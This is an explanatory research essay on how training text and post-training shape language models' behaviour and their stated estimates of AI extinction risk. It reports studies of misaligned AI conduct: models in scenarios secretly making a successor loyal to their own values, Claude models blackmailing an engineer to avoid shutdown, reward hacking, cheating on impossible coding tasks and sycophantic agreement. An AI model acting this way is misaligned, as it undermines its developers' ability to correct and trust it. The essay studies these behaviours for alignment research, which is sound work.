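The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. Each question appeared in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

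These are the shares of misaligned choices before and after post-training:

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Nearly all AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

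Before post-training, the aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the textbook questions. The misaligned documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones, even though they made up about 5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, roughly 750,000 essays of 5,000 words each. This fits the claim that one more essay about dangerous AI makes almost no difference.

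A model that chose at random would score 50%, so 51% is not evidence that the model predicted AIs would misbehave. When Tice and colleagues instead added misaligned documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the rate rose to about 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook ones. Aligned documents added at the same point lowered both rates to about 1%. These late additions contained only a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the pretraining ones.

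The team trained only one model on each mix, so its error estimates account for differences in question wording but not for chance differences between training runs. This makes the smaller gaps less certain than the large ones.

### What the filter removed

Removing text about AI from the training data lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, which suggests that something in ordinary writing about AI makes a base model more likely to produce them. The experiment can't show that alarmed authors are responsible, because the filter did not single out their writing. It deleted every document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "LLM" or "transformer", and every document that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "dangerous".

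Tice and colleagues made the filter this broad so that it would catch all 230 examples of misaligned or hostile AI in a set of documents they had labelled, and they accepted that it would also catch many other documents. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among those that triggered it most often. It also flagged an article about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking.

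The filtered model may also have learned little about what an AI assistant is. Its answers to personality tests addressed to an AI were closer to random than the ordinary model's, and the researchers suspect it hadn't learned how such a system should behave. But its answers on the scenarios were further from random than the ordinary model's. It may have chosen what a decent person would do, or the option that sounded more cooperative.

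To find out which writing matters, researchers could remove one kind at a time from the training data: safety essays, science fiction, news about misbehaving chatbots, or technical manuals. Each model in the study cost roughly $35,000 to train, so many research groups could afford to train a few more.

### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. On the article questions, the gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned documents shrank only from 36 to 29 points. This suggests that post-training does not erase everything a model learned from earlier text.

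Surprisingly, the model trained on misaligned documents made the fewest misaligned choices after post-training. Its rate fell from 51% to 27%, lower than both the ordinary model's and the filtered model's. The order was the same when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. But any explanation must also account for timing, because when misaligned documents came only at the end of the base model's training, the rate after post-training was about 48%, higher than the ordinary model's 41%.

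The post-training may have been a weak test, because its safety examples dealt mostly with users who ask for dangerous or toxic material. Few of these examples would have taught a model not to deceive its developers or seek power, the behaviors the scenarios are about. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning.

It is unclear whether further training undoes the effects. A forum post about an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that models drifted back towards their previous behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless data. The February 2026 paper found no such drift after training on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code.

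In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

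They used three sets of tests, progressively less like the documents:

| Tests | Result |
|---|---|
| The scenarios from Tice and colleagues | Aligned documents gave the best scores and misaligned ones the worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study |
| Chat tests of deception, blackmail, compliance with OpenAI's rules and so on | Both kinds of document gave similar scores, equal to or better than those of the model with neither |
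| Agent tests, such as whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average |

OpenAI reports that the harm from misaligned documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, even though that training had no safety component. The misaligned documents gave better results than the aligned ones on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term welfare, but worse results on a blackmail test.

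The model given documents about misaligned AIs had chat scores at least as good as those of the model with no added documents. Its scores should have been worse if it copied the AIs in its documents. The OpenAI researchers suggest that documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs draw the model's attention to alignment, which helps it learn good behaviour more quickly in reinforcement learning. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests.

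Other results support the AI Futures Project's view. Tice and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on their article questions. It was trained without special documents about aligned AI but with a fuller version of the same post-training. It chose the misaligned action 14% of the time, close to the 12% for their model trained on documents about aligned AI. However, Olmo 3's pretraining was also more than ten times as long, so post-training may not fully explain its low rate.

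In the trading game by Baines and colleagues, documents about a charter made a model follow the charter 34 percentage points more often after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

Documents about good AIs also offer little protection against later training on bad examples. All the models that Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming more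 broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat, but the training didn't work.

Post-training thus seems to matter more where it directly addresses a behaviour, as the AI Futures Project argued. The large effect that remained after post-training in the study by Tice and colleagues suggests that earlier text still matters for behaviour that post-training does not cover. A reader made this point in a comment on the AI Futures Project's article, saying that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when a situation is unlike those in post-training.

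### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about its own models. In fictional tests, some versions of Claude learned that an engineer who was about to shut them down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this behaviour to gaps in safety training. The vast majority of the safety examples used to train the Claude 4 models were ordinary conversations in which the AI did not use tools. The researchers think the model treated the blackmail test's prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would.

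Training a model on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model wasn't just memorising the right answer to the test. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

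Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios, which it did not do with Opus 4.5 and later models.

There is much less evidence about the original cause. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Post-training therefore seems to have failed to remove the problem rather than created it. In a related test, in which the AI could sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the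 Claude character.

Neither result identifies the text that taught the model to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Anthropic gave a broader explanation on X, where it said it believed the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a corpus also contains many thrillers in which people blackmail each other, so a model continuing a story about a threatened character who discovers a secret affair might choose blackmail even if it had never seen an evil AI.

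The success of the new stories doesn't settle whether portrayals of evil AI caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Anthropic got an even larger improvement from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations, with no stories about good AIs, cut the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to about 3%. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to remove the portrayals of evil AI from the pretraining text, train the model again and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

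The closest available experiment provides only weak evidence that fiction shapes how models behave. Tice and colleagues midtrained models on classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. The novels improved the models much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations did, possibly because most of a novel is about other things. Anthropic's stories described an AI's reasons and inner thoughts in detail, and Anthropic used larger models. If kind robots in novels have little effect on a model, evil ones may too, at least at the size Tice and colleagues tested. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner is quoted calling self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical".

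### Experiments on stated beliefs

No published experiment appears to have changed a model's training text about AI and then asked it how likely an AI catastrophe is. The closest, *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), changed what a model learned about the people who use AI. The researchers wrote four matching sets of about 12,400 documents, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets described the same tasks but gave users different motives: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or just getting the job done. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on each set.

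Each copy came to endorse the account of users in its documents. In another experiment, the researchers mixed the documents about exploitative users with ordinary web text. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens (about 150,000, roughly the length of a long novel), the model endorsed their claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Such a small amount would probably have far less effect if scattered through pretraining.

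The models' answers also changed on subjects the documents were not about. Kumar and colleagues gave the models a psychological questionnaire that measures how good and how safe people think the world is. The models rated the world less good and less safe after reading about exploitative users than after reading about helpful ones. The documents also affected what the models said about AI companies and safety training. Writing that never mentions extinction could therefore change a model's answers about AI risk, for instance by leading it to assume that people will misuse whatever they build.

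Kumar and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI. It endorsed the claims about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time, so the documents did not lead it to express a negative view of people. But it behaved worse in a fishing game in which five AI agents share a lake and must avoid emptying it. All five groups of unmodified agents still had fish after 12 months, compared with only 5 of 15 groups in which one agent was the fine-tuned copy. These documents can therefore affect behaviour in a more realistic task than multiple-choice questions, at least when little further training follows.

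The models' stated views sometimes didn't match their behaviour. On a questionnaire, the model trained on exploitative users expressed less trust in people than the other trained models did. Yet in a game where it could send money to a stranger who might return some, it sent more than the original model did. An experiment on AI risk would have to measure stated estimates and behaviour separately.

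The wording of the question could also matter. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its constitution and then got different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". A developer could therefore teach a model how Claude regards AI risk without changing what the model says when a user asks what it thinks.

Researchers could test whether a model's expectations about AI behaviour determine the risk it states without training new models, because Tice and colleagues have released theirs. They could ask all four for the probability of extinction from AI, in many wordings, and compare the answers with the models' choices in the scenarios. If expectations do determine stated risk, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs should give the lowest estimate. But it could give a higher estimate than the filtered model, because those documents describe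 in detail the disasters that the AIs decided not to cause.

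## How post-training changes opinions learned from text

Suppose a base model, asked 100 times how likely AI is to cause human extinction, answers 1% thirty times, 10% fifty times and 50% twenty times. Its mean answer is about 15%. Post-training could shift that mean, for instance by making answers of 50% rarer and answers of 1% more common. It could narrow the spread until the model answers 10% almost every time. It could also lead the model to give no estimate of its own and instead report that experts' estimates range from below 1% to above 50%.

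These effects overlap. If the model settles on 10%, its mean falls from 15% to 10% even though the training included no evidence that the risk is lower. Surveyed researchers' estimates are skewed in the same way, so a model that had learned to imitate all of them would state a lower average risk once post-training made it consistently give a typical answer.

### Example answers

Post-training usually starts by training the model on example answers written by people or other models. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how such examples change a model's opinions. At many points during training, they asked four Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

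Researchers trained copies of each model on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot, and 72.3% of the relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains synthetic tasks and answers, and 67% of the relevant examples are supportive. On immigration, WildChat made a small Llama model's answers 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and most of the change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca made them 15 percentage points more likely to be supportive and hardly changed how often they were neutral.

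Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies and tended to avoid taking sides. Training a model on replies from another company's chatbot can thus give it that chatbot's habits. This could help explain why models from 33 developers give such similar estimates of AI risk. Olmo 3 was also trained on example answers from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

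### "As an AI language model"

Example answers also teach a model how to talk about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Kristina Šekrst counted phrases in which a machine refers to itself. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, both pretraining corpora. In the example answers for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, it occurs 2,664 times per billion. These rates imply about 1,740 occurrences in the examples and 730 in Dolma, although Dolma is about 4,000 times as large.

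Šekrst then tested a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 after each stage of training. The base model spoke as an AI in 1.8% of its continuations. This rose to 31.1% after training on example answers and barely changed in later stages. Preference training mainly changed what the model said. When asked directly about its inner life, it claimed to have one in 25.2% of answers before this stage and 12.4% afterwards.

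This suggests that the assistant's way of speaking about itself comes largely from post-training. The base model could already write about talking machines, mostly when continuing a story about a chatbot, but it rarely answered as a chatbot itself. The model is small, and Dolma only approximates its actual corpus, but errors in that approximation could hardly explain a nearly 10,000-fold difference.

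The count doesn't show where a model's estimate of AI risk comes from. If a chatbot says, "As an AI language model, I can't predict the future, but many researchers put the risk near 10%," its opening words almost certainly come from post-training. The number could come from news stories and surveys in the pretraining text, or from an example answer that another chatbot wrote. To find out, someone would have to search both the pretraining text and the example answers for sentences that give a probability of an AI catastrophe.

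### Preference ratings

In preference training, people or models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. A common version rewards preferred answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result for a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

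Here π₀ is the probability of answer y before this training, r is the reward for that answer, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from π₀.

A slight preference among raters can lead a model to give one kind of answer almost every time. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answers that call extinction unlikely to answers that call it a serious danger. The usual way of turning ratings into rewards would give the reassuring answers a reward higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If the model initially gave each kind of answer half the time, after training it would give the reassuring kind 55% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 10, and 98% with β at 20.

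Real preference data may rarely contain such a consistent preference. Bhatia and colleagues found that the better and worse answers in two popular datasets differ mostly in style and length, not stance. They describe the resulting changes in opinion as minimal, though that seems to understate the change on some topics. On climate change, one training method made supportive answers 27 points more likely. When they trained on pairs built to differ in stance, another method raised support on immigration by 53 points.

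Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models to favour one side in everyday dilemmas between cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of training. The models also got worse at taking the other side when told to. They often could no longer recognise which answer expressed it, and only a small share of the failures were outright refusals. If training on AI risk worked the same way, a chatbot trained to reassure people could also become worse at explaining why others are alarmed.

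A developer could instead choose how often each view should appear. Dierking and colleagues propose a method that rewards good answers while keeping the mix of views close to a chosen target. In their experiments, it moved models towards that target. A user who asks once would still get only one of the views.

Post-training can also make a model more responsive to the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared a base model with its post-trained version on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. Post-training left the components that retrieve answers almost unchanged but strengthened those that carry the user's stated opinion. The same model might therefore give a worried user and a sceptical user different estimates of AI risk, even if it had learned only one estimate.

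### Principles and character

Some developers reduce the need for human raters by having a model judge answers against written principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested models on sets of agree-or-disagree statements. Models trained on a single broad principle, doing what is best for humanity, appeared neutral on almost every set, unlike a model trained on more specific principles and another trained on human ratings. The paper concludes that these tests are not very useful for the neutral models, so those models may not be neutral in conversation.

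Developers can also use a principle to encourage a model to express uncertainty. Šekrst writes that Claude, under Anthropic's constitution, should neither assert nor deny that it is conscious. OLMo 2 had no such instruction, and only 12 of its 1,250 answers about inner life expressed uncertainty in their opening lines. A similar principle about AI risk could make a model answer "nobody knows" even if its corpus were full of confident predictions.

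Anthropic also rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one trait is to discuss different perspectives on controversial subjects without taking sides, but generally be happy to give opinions on other matters. The examples of controversial subjects include abortion, gun control and immigration, but not AI risk, so Claude could learn from this trait either to give its own estimate of the risk or to summarise other people's.

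Training a model to be kind and helpful may also change its opinions. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 18 models with people on survey questions and found that the models had a moderate tendency towards benevolent answers. Instruction tuning increased this tendency in the Qwen2.5 models. The effect on a model's estimate of AI risk is hard to predict, because an aversion to harm might lead it to treat extinction more seriously, but a favorable view of people might lead it to predict that they will prevent it.

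### More uniform answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety Olmo 3 loses at each stage of post-training. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks and compared their meanings. Olmo 3's Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

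| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from example answers | Change from preference pairs | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none used | none used | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its examples, which came from only two models. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. Instruct's answers to these prompts also contradicted each other less often than Think's, which suggests that Instruct's answers had converged in stance as well as wording.

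*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar drop in variety and concludes that post-training causes it. Ten answers from the Qwen3-14B base model fell into an average of 9.26 groups by wording, compared with 3.58 for the post-trained version.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the answers a model gives most often are already in the base model, and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. They trained a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked it for metaphors about time, the model never used the sandwich comparison, and 48% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The model did learn an implausible metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times.

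This seems to conflict with the experiments in which example answers quickly changed a model's opinions. The amount of training probably explains the difference, since a single odd example has much less effect than thousands that favour the same opinion. Few developers are likely to include thousands of examples about extinction. If a base model's most common estimate of extinction risk is already 10%, ordinary post-training could make the model give that answer almost every time, even without any examples about extinction.

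Post-training may also make a model better at describing opinions than at imitating the people who hold them. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave three base models and their post-trained versions 59 questions from a Pew survey about the economy. The models either answered as individual respondents or predicted the percentage of people who would choose each option. These are the errors for the largest Olmo 3 pair, on a measure that counts near misses as smaller errors:

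| Task | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as individual people | 0.443 | 0.643 |
| Predicting the percentages | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The other pairs showed the same pattern, except that post-training made almost no difference to the smallest model's predictions of percentages. When the models answered as members of particular groups, the base models produced differences between groups that were about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models produced differences roughly twice their real size. Post-training is therefore a likely source of the exaggerated group differences in other simulated surveys, although the two kinds of model needed different prompts.

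A chatbot asked for its own estimate of AI risk may do something similar, giving its prediction of a typical answer instead of answering like one of the many people in its training text. Its answers would then cluster narrowly around a plausible middle, even if the model had learned how much people disagree.

### Whether the pretrained opinion comes back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-trained models tend to revert to their pretrained behaviour when someone trains them further. They call this elasticity and compare it to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, a small amount of new training changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

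change in fit to post-training data / change in fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of post-training data.

OLMo 2 had about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 0.65 billion tokens of example answers. If we take the formula literally, further training would damage its fit to the examples about 6,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

To test this, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during training on example answers. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and the other way round. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in every comparison, but some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). In another test, they trained models to write positive film reviews or safe replies and then trained them on the opposite. Models that had more of the first training lost the behaviour faster and ended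 up with less of it. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

The results show that post-training can be fragile, but they are weaker evidence that pretrained opinions return. The film and safety tests trained models on the opposite behaviour, so some of the fall came from the new data. Ji and colleagues also did not test opinions on public issues. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues on AI behaviour, further training on harmless data caused no such drift, and without further training, nothing would cause a chatbot to drift back.

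A post-trained model can also return to its earlier answers when its chat format is removed. Šekrst took out the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's in OLMo 2. The post-trained model then spoke as an AI in 5.2% of its continuations, down from 33.8%. When asked directly, it claimed an inner life in 32.4% of answers, up from 8.0% with the markers and close to the base model's 30.0%. At least in this small model, post-training had suppressed the earlier answers without erasing them. Someone who tests a model's views on AI risk without its usual chat format may therefore get answers that ordinary users never see.

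### How developers measure political balance

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

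The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports about 30% less bias for GPT-5. The models were least neutral when answering charged liberal questions. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias, though that is partly because people rarely ask political questions.

Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair asked for help from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the Claude models had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

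The choice of grader also mattered. GPT-5's individual judgements matched Claude's 92% of the time, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a large gap between the two graders for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Neither company's description of its test mentions AI as a topic, but neither lists every topic. OpenAI took its topics from US party platforms and cultural disputes, and Anthropic also concentrated on US politics. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a later independent test, is closer to the subject because it checks how models discuss AI companies. It found that some models play down controversies about their own creators. For example, when given OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, DeepSeek's model replied that this alone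 did not justify more regulation of DeepSeek.

AI risk would be easy to add to these tests, but a good score would say little about a model's own estimate of the risk. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the claim that AI threatens humanity, score 100% with Anthropic's method, and still tell every user that the chance of extinction is 10%. OpenAI's rules could affect the estimate more directly. If OpenAI treated AI risk as a political subject, giving a personal estimate could count as a fault, and training against that fault would make the model more likely to summarise other people's estimates instead.

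### Asking every stage the same question

To separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training, researchers would have to ask a base model and each later version of it the same questions about AI risk. No published study appears to have done this, and Kauk tested no base models.

The closest comparison concerns ordinary politics. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that instruction tuning had small or moderate effects on most questions but reversed a model's leaning on a few. For example, it reversed the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's leaning on a question about digitalisation. A similar reversal on AI risk would be easy to miss in a test that averages results across many subjects.

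Base models are hard to survey because they often don't answer questions. In that study, the Llama and OLMo base models didn't reply "yes" or "no" unless the prompt included examples. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) deals with this by giving base and post-trained models the same beginning of an answer and comparing how they continue it. Researchers can also skip questions and measure the probability each model assigns to a given sentence. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an existing dataset of statements that either emphasise or play down existential risk from AI, which would suit this method.

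Researchers could give every released version of Olmo 3 the start of an interview in which someone is about to name a probability, and collect a thousand continuations. For the mean estimate,

final mean = base mean + change from example answers + change from preference pairs + change from reinforcement learning.

They would need to record the median and the spread as well, since a narrower spread can lower the mean by itself. They should also vary the speaker, who could be an AI safety researcher, a sceptical engineer or a chatbot.

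If the base model's estimates already centred on 10% and post-training only made them more uniform, the number would come mainly from the pretraining and midtraining text. If they centred on 25% and fell to 10% after training on the example answers, post-training would have caused the drop. But if the base model gave 10% only when the speaker was a chatbot, the number might have come from earlier chatbots' answers that had reached the web.

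## Whether developers should correct or preserve the web's view

If a developer learned that its model's estimate of extinction risk came mostly from the few people who write about AI, it could keep the estimate, replace it with a survey result, or train the model to answer differently. Keeping the estimate would not be neutral, because the developer has already chosen which pages to train on and which answers to reward.

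### Five answers to the same question

Suppose a user asks a model the broadest extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Five policies would lead to these answers:

| The developer's aim | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the view learned from text | About 10%, if today's models are a guide |
| Match the public's surveyed opinion | No percentage, but 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
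| Match surveyed experts | 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean) |
| Report the range of views and decline to choose | The middle 90% of researchers gave anything from 0% to 70% |
| Reason from evidence | One estimate with its reasons, which ran from 1% to 64% when Opper polled 49 models |

The first answer is a guess, because models say 10% after post-training, and the text alone might favour a higher or lower number. For the second, the pollster asked how concerned people were, so the answer isn't a percentage. A developer could commission a survey that asks for a probability, but the result would depend heavily on the wording. The range in the last row comes from a question about a broader set of catastrophes.

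Matching the experts could mean matching researchers' median estimate, 5%, or their mean, 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Five imaginary researchers who answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60% have the same median and mean. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of these five answers and converting back gives a third result, about 8%.

The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the correct estimate, because then

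Pr(catastrophe) = Σ_i Pr(researcher i is right) · p_i = (1% + 5% + 5% + 10% + 60%) / 5 = 16.2%.

Careless answers usually distort the median less than the mean. If the last researcher had typed 99%, the mean would rise to 24% but the median would stay at 5%. Neither is simply "what experts think", so a model that follows this policy should give both.

The choice of experts matters even more, since Karger and colleagues found a median estimate of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. AI researchers know how the systems work, while superforecasters have a record of predicting other things well, and it isn't obvious which matters more here.

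Still, one practical advantage of this policy is that anyone can look up a published survey and check whether a model reports it correctly. But the answer goes out of date. Researchers gave the 5% figure in 2023, and a model that repeats it in late 2026 should at least mention the year.

### Whether writers know more than everyone else

The best argument for keeping the web's view is that people who write about AI may know more about it than people who don't. Someone who has spent years studying how AI systems fail has more to write than someone who has never thought about it. Web text therefore gives the specialist more weight, whereas a public survey counts both people equally. That could make web text a better basis for a forecast than a survey.

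But text also gives extra weight to people who are paid to write, who enjoy arguing or who are unusually frightened. Let ē be the average error in people's estimates, positive if they are too high, and let C be the shift caused by some people writing more than others (the covariance term in the earlier formula). The average error in the text is ē + C. The text is more accurate than the survey only if C has the opposite sign to ē and is less than twice ē's size.

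In the invented example, the mean estimate was 12% among the people surveyed and 20% in the text. The text would be closer to the best possible estimate if that estimate were 18%, but the survey would be closer if it were 8%.

Nobody knows the best possible estimate of AI risk, so the argument for preserving the web's view depends on whether people who write about the risk are better informed than those who don't. There is little evidence that they are. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

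Preserving the web's view would also take work, because ordinary post-training can accidentally change a model's answers about extinction. A developer who wanted to preserve that view would have to measure the base model's answers and train the finished model to give the same answers.

### Whether the public's opinion should count

Everyone has a stake in whether AI causes a catastrophe, which is a good reason to care what the public thinks, and surveys can include people who never post online. But a forecast's popularity is not in itself evidence that it is right, so the public's stake doesn't justify having models copy its forecast.

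Bayes' rule shows when a poll would be evidence:

odds of high risk after the poll = odds before the poll × Pr(this poll result | high risk) / Pr(this poll result | low risk).

If films and headlines would have frightened 73% of Americans whether the risk from AI was high or low, the poll result is equally likely in either case and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk.

Large groups sometimes forecast well, usually when many people each know something different. Nurses and truck drivers know things about AI at work that researchers don't, so a survey about jobs could pool useful knowledge. But few people have comparable experience to help them judge whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves.

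The value of a survey also depends on why people were silent. Some don't care about the debate. If asked for a probability, they may make one up on the spot, and little is lost if a model never learns it. Others care but don't have time to write, doubt that anyone would read them, or write in a language that developers exclude from the training data. A survey recovers these people's opinions, which the corpus lacks. Pollsters could separate the two groups by offering "don't know" as an answer and asking people how much they had thought about the subject.

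People who ignore the debate about AI risk can still care about its outcome, though. Someone who has never read about AI safety would still object to dying in an accident that other people had judged worth risking. This is why the public's views matter much more for policy than for forecasts.

Even on policy, a model doesn't have to adopt the majority's opinion. It could report that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and explain the arguments on both sides. A user in Brazil or Poland may also wonder why American opinion should be the default.

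### Offering several views

Researchers in a field called pluralistic alignment study how an AI should serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, defines three approaches:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
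- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a particular perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

On the extinction question, an Overton-pluralistic model would explain in one reply why some researchers say 0%, many say 5% or 10%, and a few say more than half. A steerable model would answer as a sceptical engineer if the user asked it to. A distributional model matched to the surveyed researchers would give 47% of users an estimate of 10% or higher and the rest a lower one.

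Matching a population suits a simulated survey, but it's a bad way to inform someone who asks once. A common way to score a forecast q is its squared distance from the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If q varies at random from user to user around an average q̄, then

average of (q − o)² = (q̄ − o)² + Var(q).

A lower score is better. The researchers' standard deviation was 23 points, so Var(q) is about 0.053. If no catastrophe happened, telling every user 16.2% would score 0.026, while giving each user the estimate of a randomly chosen researcher would score 0.079 on average. The random answers would also score worse on average if a catastrophe did happen.

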